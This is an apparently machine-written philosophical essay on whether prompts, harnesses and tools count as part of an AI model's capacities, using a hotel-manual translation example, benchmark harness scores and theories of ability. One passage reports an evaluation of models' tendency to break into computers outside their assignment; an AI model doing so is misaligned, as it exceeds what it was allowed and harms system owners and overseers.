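# Whether prompts, scaffolds and tools are part of an AI system's own capacities

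## Models, prompts, scaffolds and tools

Current AI systems combine a trained language model with instructions, programs and data that people add around it. Changing these additions can make the same model perform much better or worse. A capacity is a standing power to do a kind of thing reliably. When a system succeeds only with a particular instruction or program in place, the model may have had the capacity all along, or the capacity may belong to the whole system. This question matters most when the task is to notice a harm, because people who judge a failure usually ask what the failing party was able to notice. Work on it draws on philosophical theories of ability, the idea that minds and agents can extend into their tools, and experiments with language models.

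### The parts of a system

A language model is a neural network, which passes data through layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The weights usually stay fixed after release, and nothing a user types changes them.

To produce text, the network also needs a tokenizer and a sampling procedure. The tokenizer cuts the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a number. The network uses this sequence to score every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. A sampling setting called temperature controls how often the procedure picks a token other than the top-scoring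 one. At any temperature above zero, the same model with the same input can give a warning on one run and none on the next. The bare model is the trained network with only the tokenizer and sampling procedure, and no added safety prompt, checking program or tools.

The prompt is the text that the model receives before it answers. Part of it is the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a program that assembles the system prompt from modules for a persona, stored memories, guidance on tools, facts about the computing environment, safety and policy rules, and specialised skills. The user prompt adds the request and any attached documents. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each piece came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, ranks these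 sources. OpenAI's system messages outrank the application developer's, which outrank the user's, and text inside a document or a tool's output has no authority by default. A safety prompt, which tells the model to look for harm without saying where it is or whether there is any, can appear at any of these levels.

A model alone only produces text. To make it act, engineers build a scaffold, or harness, around it, which is a program that feeds it text, stores notes, calls tools and orders its steps. The simplest scaffold is a loop. As Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) describe it in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, the program receives a prompt, calls the model, carries out the action the model chose, feeds back the result and calls the model again. Definitions of the scaffold vary. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) includes everything except the model, even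 the sampling settings and the rule that assigns subtasks to models. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness by its aim, which is to give the model exactly the context it needs at every step. This second definition is directly relevant to noticing, because a model cannot notice information that its scaffold leaves out of its context.

The scaffold connects the model to memory files, tools and helper models. The network itself retains nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold saves text to memory files on disk and reads it back into later prompts. Tools are outside programs or data sources, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The model writes a request in a set form, and the scaffold runs the program and adds the result to the prompt. Helper models take over a subtask or review the main model's work.

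A checking scaffold makes the model, or a second model, review an action for harm before it goes ahead. This differs from a safety prompt, whose instructions are, in the words of Gertler and colleagues, "model-visible context, not an enforced permission rule", so a model may fail to follow them. A mandatory check has to run outside the model's discretion. OpenAI runs an automated review of this kind on some requests before the answer appears, and if the answer cannot go out safely, the user sees a notice instead.

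Different people control these parts.

| Part | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|
| Weights and tokenizer | The company that trains the model; for open-weight models, also anyone who downloads and retrains them |
| Sampling settings | The deployer, within limits that the model's developer sets |
| System prompt | The deployer, sometimes beneath a layer of instructions from the model's developer |
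| User prompt | The user |
| Scaffold | The company that builds the product |
| Memory files | The user and the agent, which both write to them |
| Tools | Often outside parties; the deployer or user decides which to connect |
| Helper models | Whoever builds the scaffold, or the model's developer where the check comes with the service |

One company may fill most of these roles. OpenAI trains the model GPT-5 and runs ChatGPT, a system that the *International AI Safety Report* describes as several models joined to a chat interface, web access and other software. In other products, the roles are split among four or five parties that never communicate with one another, and not every party can see what the others have added. OpenAI notes that users may be unaware of system and developer messages, and that developers may be unaware of OpenAI's own messages.

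The additions can make a large difference. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of mobile-app programming in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also cite a preliminary OpenAI result on conduct rather than skill. In one evaluation, its models' measured tendency to break into computers outside their assignment could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with a released product's harness and system prompt. Neither result shows which part of the system caused the difference, and writers disagree even about what counts as part of the model and what counts as its working conditions.

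### A translation and a missed danger

Suppose a hotel chain has an AI agent translate its housekeeping manual from English into Portuguese. One paragraph tells cleaners to mix bleach with an acidic descaler to remove stubborn stains, which would produce chlorine gas. The agent translates the paragraph fluently and returns the file without comment. Someone then runs the same model on the same manual, but adds a sentence to the prompt telling it to check the text for anything that could injure a reader before translating. This time the model flags the paragraph and explains that the mixture gives off chlorine gas. The weights are the same in both runs, and the added sentence does not mention bleach or say which page to check.

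Although the hotel example is invented, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) documented the same pattern in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. Models often translated harmful passages without objection, but did so far less when the prompt told them to run a safety check first. The passages were hateful, violent or sexual, and the researchers treated refusal as the right response. They took this standard from the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters, which, they report, requires members to turn down material that could harm the public interest. For the hotel manual, a note to the client would be enough.

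The difference matters because silence can be a matter of policy. The *Model Spec* tells OpenAI's models to comply when a user asks them to translate or summarise sensitive text that the user has supplied, on the ground that someone who already has the text gains little from a translation. A model that silently translates an extremist pamphlet may therefore be behaving roughly as its developer intended. No such policy explains the silence about the bleach, since a warning beside the translation would withhold nothing. The same document also tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent real-world harm "when it identifies a dangerous situation". Whether a line in a manual counts as imminent harm is arguable, but in any case the duty starts only once the model has identified the danger, and whether it could have done so is the point in dispute. (These rules come from the October 2025 edition.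 The changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list for the August 2026 revision do not mention either of them.)

### Two descriptions of the same failure

On one description, the bare model was able to notice the danger but failed to. Its weights already held the fact that bleach and acid make chlorine, and the ability to apply it to a page of text. The extra sentence only prompted the model to use them. Chu and colleagues describe their findings this way, writing that current models "inherently possess the ability" to tell harmful content from harmless, and that this ability "is not always activated".

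On the rival description, only the model with its prompt could spot a danger while translating. The second run therefore displayed an assisted ability, which is something an agent can do with a given aid but cannot do, or does much less reliably, without it. In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Sean Trott urges similar care about which system gets credit for an ability. A model connected to a calculator will probably answer arithmetic questions more accurately than the model alone, so the claim that language models can do arithmetic leaves open which system the speaker means. Anyone who wants a maths tutor needs to know which it is, just as a hotel chain buying a translating agent needs to know whether the agent it gets will notice dangers.

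The two sides could agree on how often the model flags dangerous passages with and without the safety prompt. Much of their disagreement is about the word "notice", which can mean either judging a passage dangerous when asked about it or spotting the danger without being asked, while doing other work. A defender of the second description can accept that the bare model is able to do the first but deny that it is able to do the second.

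The comparison with a calculator doesn't settle the matter either. A calculator supplies the answer, whereas the safety prompt supplies only the question. Because the prompt contains no chemistry and no page number, it looks like a mere reminder, which favours the first description. But the manual is long and full of harmless advice about towels, so thinking to ask the question may be harder than answering it.

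### Capacity and lapse

A capacity can exist while nobody is using it. A sleeping pianist can still play the piano, in the sense that matters to someone hiring a pianist. A lapse is a failure to use a capacity that one has. An observer cannot tell from a single silent translation whether the translator lapsed or lacked the capacity.

A single success doesn't prove a capacity either, because a capacity requires reliability. The model must flag harmful manuals and let harmless ones through. If it flags every manual whenever a prompt mentions harm, it hasn't recognised anything about the manual in question. Because outputs are sampled, a single correct warning may also be luck, so the evidence has to come from many runs over many texts.

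A model can fail because it had no opportunity to succeed, even if it has the needed capacity and didn't lapse. Suppose the scaffold splits the manual into pages and sends them to the model one at a time. Page 12 tells cleaners to add "product B" to the bleach, and page 40 identifies product B as an acid. The model never has both facts at once, so it can't spot the danger. The people who built the scaffold are the ones to ask about this failure.

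### Recognising a harm and acting on it

A model that gives no warning may have failed to recognise the danger, or it may have recognised it and done nothing. Policy can prevent a model from acting on a danger it recognises, and so can the form of the product. OpenAI observes that when an application processes the model's output, the output typically has to follow a precise format. If the hotel's software accepts only a Portuguese text, the model has no place to put a warning. A system can also give a warning without recognising any danger, as when it attaches the same disclaimer to every document it translates.

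Chu and colleagues checked whether each model's verdict on a passage matched what it did next. A match meant that the model refused after judging the text harmful, or proceeded after not judging it harmful. The match rate exceeded 93.5% for every model. This suggests that models mostly act on a verdict once they reach one, and so that the problem lies earlier, in reaching it. But the comparison needs a stated verdict, and an ordinary translation contains none, so it cannot show whether a model that translates without comment has detected the harm internally.

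### Why the choice matters for blame

People usually excuse an agent for missing what it could not have noticed. Suppose two human translators miss the same problem in a manual about chemicals and produce the same Portuguese page. One never learned any chemistry, while the other trained as a chemist but wasn't paying attention. Most people would blame the chemist and excuse the other translator, and would then ask why the hotel didn't have anyone check the manual.

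The two descriptions of the model differ in the same way. If the bare model had the capacity and lapsed, the failure counts against the model, and the company that trained it faces questions about why it tends to translate without checking. If only the model with a safety prompt could notice, the bare model has the first translator's excuse, and whoever deployed it without that prompt faces the questions instead. That excuse is weak for a human who caused their own ignorance or took on work they knew was beyond them. A model chooses neither its training nor its assignments, so in its case the responsibility falls on the people who made those choices.

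Developers can be at fault for drawing out a harmful capacity even if the model had it all along, as a Chinese criminal case shows. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's model, of producing obscene materials for profit. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), the defendants argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. The court looked instead at how they had altered the system prompts, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction.

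None of this requires a view on whether AI systems are conscious or fully responsible agents. Suppose carbon monoxide fills a kitchen and the household alarm stays silent, either because it is a smoke alarm with no carbon monoxide sensor or because its carbon monoxide sensor failed to trigger. An inspector can tell which, and the finding affects whether the complaint should go to the landlord who chose the alarm or the factory that made it, though nobody thinks either kind of alarm is aware of anything. Trott similarly holds that one can usefully describe a ship and its navigators as a single cognitive system without asserting that they share a consciousness. Even if no AI system can deserve blame and all of it belongs to people, how to divide it among them would still depend in part on what the model could have noticed.

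## The boundary between a model and its working conditions

Before we can say what a model could have noticed, we have to decide what counts as part of the model, and whether that includes the sentence asking it to check. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin give a detailed answer in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, which they wrote for people who test models and which does not discuss blame.

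### The core function

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The network's architecture and weights determine this function. The hardware makes no difference, because people don't usually claim that GPT-4 can do something on one set of chips and not on another.

They call everything else a background condition. That includes the tokenizer and the sampling procedure, so their model includes even less than the bare model, which has both. Content filters, any prompt the developer inserts before the user's first message, and any outside program that acts on the output are also background conditions.

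Harding and Sharadin leave out the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model, because evaluators sometimes vary it. This looks odd, since a network trains with one particular tokenizer, but they cite an experiment in which splitting the input differently significantly improved language models' scores on a set of grid puzzles. Trott counts the tokenizer's work as part of a plain language model. Harding and Sharadin could accept this, because they regard the choice of boundary as "largely conventional" and think the right one is whichever best serves the aims of model evaluation.

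They do constrain the convention, with what they call the fixed point view. To the extent that evaluators keep a feature of the scaffolding the same in every evaluation of a model, it makes sense to count that feature as part of the model. On this view, a way of individuating models is principled if and only if it "identifies a fixed-point in the conditions under which the model is evaluated". They add that when scaffolding chains many model calls together in complex ways, it seems appropriate to treat the result as a new model.

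The boundary therefore depends on evaluators' habits. If nobody tests a model without its developer's system prompt, the prompt counts as part of the model. Once an outsider runs a single test without the prompt, it no longer counts, although the product hasn't changed. Evaluators can tolerate this because they mainly need to know what two test results have in common.

### What stands in for trying

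A model can have a capability without using it, so it can fail under one prompt and still have the capability. This suggests that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners work with this simple definition, but they reject it because success can be a coincidence. Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer without adding the numbers. A model that has memorised the answers to a test raises the same problem.

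Harding and Sharadin's repair borrows from an old analysis of human ability, on which a person is able to do something if they would do it if they tried. In their version, a model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions under which, across a range of test cases, it reliably succeeds when it tries. Philosophers often explain trying in terms of a will, which a language model may not have. Harding and Sharadin ask only whether the output "is best explained by its being directed at" the task.

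One proposed test of whether a model is attempting a task looks at how its output responds to changes in the input. The output should change when the tester alters something that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. If a model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 changes its answer, but replacing the plus sign with "plus" does not. A model told to output 57 fails the test, because its answer stays at 57 when the numbers change. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so a model that tries to add and gets the sum wrong can still pass.

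To evaluate a model, the tester runs many cases under several sets of background conditions and discards the outputs that were not attempts. The model has the capability if the attempts reliably succeed under at least one set. For the hotel manual, a tester could replace the acidic descaler with water, then restore the descaler and reword the sentence. If the warning disappears with water but remains after the rewording, the original warning was an attempt to identify danger. A model that attaches a warning to every manual would fail this test.

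On this account, a safety prompt mainly changes what the model attempts. Harding and Sharadin say the same of worked examples in a prompt, but they think asking for step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. They think training on human ratings also affects what models attempt, since it leaves most models able to write hate speech but much less likely to try.

The account therefore supports the view that the hotel's translator had the ability all along. Its silent translation was not an attempt to find dangers, so the tester discards it. But the hotel is complaining about those discarded runs. It wanted a translator that would look for dangers without being told, and an analysis that excludes every failure to look cannot show whether the hotel got one.

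Harding and Sharadin can partly answer this complaint. They recommend measuring both how often a model tries and how well it does when it tries. They also recognise a "deployment-specific" ability, which the tester measures by holding fixed whatever the deployment holds fixed. A model behind a perfect content filter would keep the general ability to produce hate speech but lack the deployment-specific one, much as a person who can break vases may be unable to break one in thick bubble wrap.

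A model that never tries is a harder case for the view that a model is able to do whatever it would succeed at if it tried. Even if the model would succeed, it may seem wrong to call it able. One suggested amendment is that some route to success must be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a reasonable probability of taking it. A translator that almost never looks for dangers unless asked would do badly by that standard. It is also disputed whether one successful prompt is enough for a model to count as having a capacity, and the answer depends on evidence about how models respond to many different prompts.

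What a model can do also differs from what a user can do with it. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that cannot create malware itself. The reverse could happen at the hotel. A manager who can type instructions and knows to ask for a check can use the model to find dangers, but one whose screen has only a "translate" button cannot do this with the same model.

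### Three places to draw the line

The narrowest boundary includes only the weights and the architecture. On this view, both of the hotel's runs used the same model, and the extra sentence was a working condition. This makes it easy to say what a change of prompt did. A capacity defined this way is also close to what philosophers call a narrow ability, which depends only on what the agent is like. The drawback is that a function from token lists to scores never translates a manual by itself, so any claim about what it can do is a claim about what it does in some surroundings.

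Even the weights can change during a task. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a puzzle-solving system that runs on a pruned and compressed version of an open model. One of its contest entries swaps in differently trained weights after six hours. By Harding and Sharadin's criterion, that entry uses one model for the first six hours and another for the rest.

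A wider boundary includes whatever is always present in deployment. This is the fixed point view applied to deployments instead of evaluations. Suppose a vendor builds the check into the system prompt, as a sentence no customer can remove. Noticing the bleach is then a capacity of the vendor's translator, but not of a competitor's translator that uses the same weights without the sentence. Customers probably think this way, since they never use the weights alone. But "always" has to be relative to some set of deployments, because the sentence is present for all of one vendor's customers, while almost nothing is present in every product built on those weights. The view also implies that customers have a different translator whenever the vendor edits the prompt.

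The widest boundary includes the whole product, with its filters, tools and helper models. If a second model reviews every translation, the product catches the bleach even if the translating model never would. Trott quotes the linguist Tal Linzen, who holds that a language model combined with a Python interpreter is no longer a language model, though it may look like one to programmers who use it. It is hard to say where such a product ends. Trott asks whether a system with a search engine includes all the web pages it indexes, and suggests counting at least the pages used in the current operation.

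Whether a sentence that the vendor supplies is inside the model depends on which of the three boundaries we use. A sentence that the hotel's manager types is outside the model on all three, and we would naturally say that the manager used the product to find the danger. So the same words, with the same effect on the same weights, can be part of the translator or not depending on who supplied them.

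### One model with two scores

Scores on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 show how much can depend on the boundary. The benchmark consists of small turn-based puzzle games shown as a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. A score of 100% means completing every level in about as few moves as a strong human player needs on a first attempt. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3% in a different setup.

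ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, describes both setups in its testing policy. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, that lets a model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. By default, ARC Prize adds no tools such as code execution.

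| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, and the others come from Faisal. "Effort" sets how much the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the Standard harness, at 81.2%.

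On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rises from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it is at least 98.4% at every setting from medium up. At high effort, the runs cost about $19,000 with the adapter and about $41,000 on the Standard harness. The gap in scores is probably so large because the model spends much of its reasoning on the Standard harness redoing earlier work.

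OpenAI gave that explanation for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), gives the details. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the conversation instead, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

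OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents 99.9% as the model's score, while Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness. On the narrowest boundary, neither description is right, because the higher and lower scores come from the same weights under different working conditions. Even the lower score is not the model's alone. A network that retains nothing between calls cannot play a game of many moves unless a program, in this case the Standard harness, gives it a record of the earlier moves.

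The two figures support different claims. The 100% is better evidence of a capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense. They argue that testing every model under identical conditions is unfair, because the same conditions can hold back some models more than others. A fair comparison would test each model under the conditions that are best for it, excluding any that do the task for it. The 70.3% is more relevant to someone who plans to run GPT-6.2 Astra through a plain interface. ARC Prize similarly states that its two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions".

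The remaining question is whether the adapter does part of the task. ARC Prize worried about this kind of help from the start. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper introducing the benchmark, announced that official scores would use no harness, only a short prompt telling the model that it was playing a game and should win. It reports that a harness from Duke University raised one model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such gains reflect the designers' knowledge of particular games. The adapter gives the model back its own earlier reasoning and contains no knowledge of particular games.

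Other harnesses give the model a method for solving problems. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built one for *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with this harness and unchanged weights, compared with 13.3% on the official harness. Part of the gain may come from rerunning lower-scoring games at a higher effort setting and keeping the better result.

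The hotel's safety prompt is more like this third harness than like the adapter. It tells the model what kind of thing to do, though the model still has to do it, whereas the adapter only stops the model from losing its own work. One can therefore credit GPT-6.2 Astra with the full 100% and still deny that the hotel's bare model can notice dangers unasked.

The boundary can also move over time. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will end up inside models. It gives the precedent of step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside program around GPT-3 and was later released as part of OpenAI's o1 model. Checking for harm could also move into the model. If a developer trained its model to look for dangers before translating, the hotel would no longer need the extra sentence, and the dispute over whether the ability was the model's own would end for that model.

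### Models and systems in European law

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems to assign legal duties. According to its preamble, a model is not an AI system on its own and becomes one only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. The Act does not define "AI model" itself, but it defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems.

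The Act sets different duties for models and systems. The provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, apply to systems. In the hotel example, the trained network is the model, and the translating agent with its scaffold and upload page is the system. A tendency to translate hazards without comment looks like a limitation that the model's provider should disclose, though the Act doesn't mention anything so specific.

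The legal boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. The Act does not settle whether a system prompt is part of the model when the model's developer inserts it ahead of every customer's instructions. The Act also allows an assessment of a model to include its surroundings. When the European Commission decides whether a model poses a systemic risk, it can consider, among other criteria, which tools the model has access to.

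The Act's purpose also leads to a different view of when a model becomes a new one. For Harding and Sharadin, any retraining produces a new model because it changes the weights. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission needed to establish who should write the documentation, and counting every small adjustment as a new model would have put that burden on thousands of firms.

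### Whether a convention can settle blame

If the boundary of a model is a convention, it may seem that we can't use it to decide who is at fault. Whether the translator "had the capacity" to notice the bleach would depend on where somebody found it useful to draw the boundary, and a vendor could escape criticism by drawing it somewhere else.

Part of this worry comes from confusing what the word "model" refers to, which the convention decides, with how often a given arrangement flags dangerous passages. The weights flag them at one rate with a plain translation request and at another with a safety prompt, wherever the boundary is drawn. Once the parties agree on which arrangement they are discussing, whether it could notice the danger is a question of fact.

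Boundaries set by convention also often settle who is responsible. A surveyor may have chosen the line between two gardens in 1920, and it still determines who has to pay when a tree falls. It can do this because both neighbours could find out beforehand where it was. The AI Act's division between models and systems could work the same way, to the extent that its definitions are clear enough for companies to know in advance which side they are on.

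Harding and Sharadin's convention, however, was made to track what evaluators hold fixed, whereas a judgement of fault needs to track what each party controlled and could have foreseen. Even if a system prompt appears in every evaluation, the vendor may have been able to change it in a minute. The narrowest boundary is useful here because it separates the network's contribution from the vendor's. An investigator who treats the whole product as one thing can correctly say that it missed the danger, but not whether the network was unable to recognise chlorine gas or the vendor never instructed it to check.

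Requiring vendors to define the model consistently can prevent them from avoiding blame by changing what counts as part of it. A company that counts its adapter as part of the model when it announces a benchmark score should not be free to call the same adapter an outside condition when the product misses a hazard.

The objection is stronger against blaming the model itself. Who pays for a fallen tree can depend on where a surveyor drew the property line, but whether someone deserves resentment for a careless act does not seem to depend on which description of them is convenient for testers. If an AI system could deserve blame in that sense, its boundary would have to follow from facts about the agent, such as which parts form and carry out its decisions, rather than from a convention for comparing test scores.

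## Ability with an aid: the eyeglasses comparison

Philosophers of action can separate an agent from its circumstances by asking which of its abilities would remain if its surroundings changed. This method doesn't depend on what testers find convenient. A person who needs glasses to read is a useful test case because the glasses are not part of her body, yet most people would say that she can read. If a safety prompt is like a pair of glasses, perhaps the hotel's translator could notice dangers in the same sense that she can read.

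### Narrow and wide ability

The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin divides abilities into narrow and wide ones, an account Clarke examines in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*. A narrow ability to do something is "what it takes" to do it, which includes the skill or know-how and the physical and psychological capacity to use it. Someone who knows how to play the guitar lacks the narrow ability to play it while fast asleep or fully paralysed. A wide ability is a narrow ability together with the means and opportunity to use it. A guitarist lacks the wide ability to play if the only guitar is in a locked closet, or if a bully will tackle anyone who reaches for it.

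Vihvelin holds that two people who are exact duplicates and live under the same laws of nature must have exactly the same narrow abilities. Such duplicates are imaginary for people but common for language models, which can be copied exactly. The hotel's two runs used the same weights, so the bare model had the same narrow abilities in both, and the added sentence can only have changed its wide ones. We still don't know whether the model had the narrow ability to spot dangers while translating, only that it had this ability in both runs or in neither.

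The result also changes if the agent is the running instance, meaning the network while it processes one particular text. The safety prompt is outside the weights, but it alters the numbers that the network computes for everything after it. A reminder similarly alters something in a translator's brain, so a translator who has just heard one is not a duplicate of a translator who hasn't. Since Vihvelin allows narrow abilities to come and go with sleep, she has no obvious reason to deny that a reminder could give someone a narrow ability for an hour.

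Clarke suggests that the duplicates test may be part of what Vihvelin means by "narrow". Clarke also notes that, on some theories, what a person can think about depends partly on her history and surroundings, so duplicates could differ in which thoughts they can have. This is less of a problem for two copies of one model, which share a training history.

The distinction between general and specific ability sounds similar but is separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates it with a trained tennis player. She has the general ability to serve even when she is miles from any court and has no racket. She has the specific ability too when she stands at the service line with a racket and ball. The two distinctions classify cases differently when the obstacle is inside the agent. Vetter and Jaster point out in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017) that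 a drunk person loses the narrow ability to do a handstand but keeps the general one. The sleeping pianist likewise keeps only the general ability to play.

General abilities also differ in the range of conditions they cover. The encyclopedia calls an ability "local" if the agent can use it only in a narrow range of conditions, such as a tennis player's ability to serve only in still air on a well-kept court. A model that flags dangers only with one wording of the prompt would have a very local ability, even if it succeeded every time with that wording.

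### A key and its lock

Some of a thing's powers may depend partly on what is outside it. Philosophers call fragility a disposition because a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. In 2003 Jennifer McKitrick argued that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that an object could have one while its perfect duplicate lacked it. In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (2017), Park sets out McKitrick's argument and tries to refute it.

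McKitrick looks for four marks of a disposition. The property should have a characteristic result, such as breaking. Certain circumstances should typically bring that result about. The result should follow if the object were in those circumstances. The property should also have a name that describes it as a disposition. A key's power to open a certain door, an example McKitrick takes from Sydney Shoemaker, has all four marks. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key can no longer open that door, so McKitrick concludes that the key has lost a disposition without changing in itself. She argues similarly that a city stops being vulnerable to bombers once it has a perfect air defence system outside its limits.

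Park replies that the key has lost nothing. It would still open the door if someone put the old lock back, and an object can keep a disposition it has no chance to show. Park also argues that extrinsic dispositions explain nothing. The key's shape and solidity account for the door's opening, so there is no reason to suppose the key has a further property that depends on the lock. Finally, Park says that a piece of glass alone in the universe would still be fragile, because it would break if a hammer struck it.

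Park's test for having a disposition is too easy to pass, though he is right that the locksmith doesn't change what the key itself contributes. The key would open any door in the street if someone fitted the old lock to it, so by the same reasoning it has the power to open every door in the street. Someone who asks whether a key opens the back door wants to know about the lock that is there now. Clarke finds a similar problem in Vihvelin's analysis, which is based on what an object would do if it kept some internal property. A soft-boiled egg would bounce if it kept its shape when it hit the floor, so the analysis apparently implies that soft-boiled eggs are disposed to bounce.

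The same looseness would make it trivially true that the hotel's bare model can notice the bleach. The model would flag the paragraph if someone added the right sentence, but it would also do so if the added sentence described the danger in full. A useful claim about ability has to limit which changes to the surroundings it allows. It can't rule out all of them, or there would be no sense in which the tennis player can serve when she is off the court.

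Vetter and Jaster accept McKitrick's conclusion as an exception, but hold that dispositions depend mainly on what an object is like in itself. Vetter's own theory, as Giannini and Tugby describe it, allows both kinds of power. The baritone Dietrich Fischer-Dieskau and the pianist Gerald Moore could perform Schubert's *Winterreise*, a song cycle for voice and piano, together but not alone. Vetter says that they had a joint potentiality to perform it, and that Fischer-Dieskau had an extrinsic potentiality to perform it with Moore.

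Both sides of the dispute about the translator could say that, in the hotel's second run, the model and the safety prompt jointly had the power to pick out the bleach, and that the model had the power to do it with the prompt. But this gives the hotel no complaint against the model for the first run, just as nobody could fault Fischer-Dieskau for failing to perform *Winterreise* on a night when Moore, his pianist, stayed at home.

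### The argument from eyeglasses

The comparison with glasses promises more than this, because it seems to make the ability the model's own. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A short-sighted driver can read road signs when she wears her glasses.
2. That ability is hers.
3. A safety prompt stands to a model as the glasses stand to the driver.
4. So a model's ability to recognise harm with a safety prompt is the model's own.

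It is hard to deny that the driver can read signs with her glasses on, but she may be unable to read them without glasses. An examiner who watches her read a sign with her glasses on learns almost nothing about her eyesight without them. If she wears them because she needs them, the examiner should expect her to do badly when she takes them off.

The comparison therefore counts both for and against the translator. If the safety prompt is like a pair of glasses, the model in the hotel's first run is like the driver without hers. We would usually say that she couldn't read the sign, not that she could and had a lapse, and if we criticized her, it would be for driving without her glasses. So the comparison suggests that the bare model couldn't have noticed the bleach in the first run, even when someone uses it to show that the model could.

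The claim that the ability is the driver's own is also ambiguous. Park gives being a brother as an example of an extrinsic property, since he would lose it if his brother ceased to exist. It is still a property of Park, not of a larger object made of two brothers. Similarly, reading signs with glasses can be something the driver does, and does well, even though she couldn't do it if the glasses broke. "Her own ability" can mean an ability that belongs to her, or one that she has purely because of what she is like. The argument is plausible on the first meaning, but the conclusion that the bare model had the capacity all along requires the second.

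Knowing what the signs mean is a narrow ability that helps explain the driver's success, and she keeps it when she takes the glasses off. If she lent the glasses to someone equally short-sighted who had never learned to read, that person would see the letters clearly but not understand them. A safety prompt likewise wouldn't help a model that had learned no chemistry. The hotel's second run is therefore some evidence that the bare model can judge a passage dangerous when asked. But the dispute is about whether it can notice the danger while doing other work, and the glasses argument doesn't settle that.

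The weakest step is the claim that a safety prompt is like a pair of glasses. Glasses sharpen everything in front of the driver, but they contain no information about stop signs and don't direct her attention to them. The model receives the whole bleach paragraph in both runs, and the safety prompt tells it what sort of thing to look for.

This difference gives each side an argument. The unprompted model had all the information it needed, while a driver without her glasses does not, so the model's failure looks more like a lapse of attention than like poor eyesight. But the prompt also does part of the task. Suppose a driving examiner wants to know whether a learner notices road signs. Letting her wear glasses doesn't spoil the test, but asking "Is there a sign here that you should obey?" does, because the examiner has then done some of the noticing for her.

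Prompts also vary in how much they reveal about what the model should notice. "Check for anything that could injure a reader" leaves nearly all of the search to the model. "Check the cleaning instructions for dangerous mixtures" leaves much less, and "Does page 12 tell people to make chlorine gas?" leaves only a question of chemistry. The more a prompt reveals, the less the model's success tells us about whether it would notice a danger by itself. Glasses don't vary in this way, because a stronger lens may give the driver a clearer view but doesn't direct the driver's attention to the sign.

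Some aids to a model are much more like glasses. Suppose the hotel uploads a blurred scan of its manual, and the scaffold sharpens the image before the model reads it. This makes warnings, recipes and advice about towels equally clear. If the model then flags the bleach without being asked, it alone has noticed the problem, and we should credit it as we credit the driver. A safety prompt is more like a checklist, which also directs attention and leaves the work to the user.

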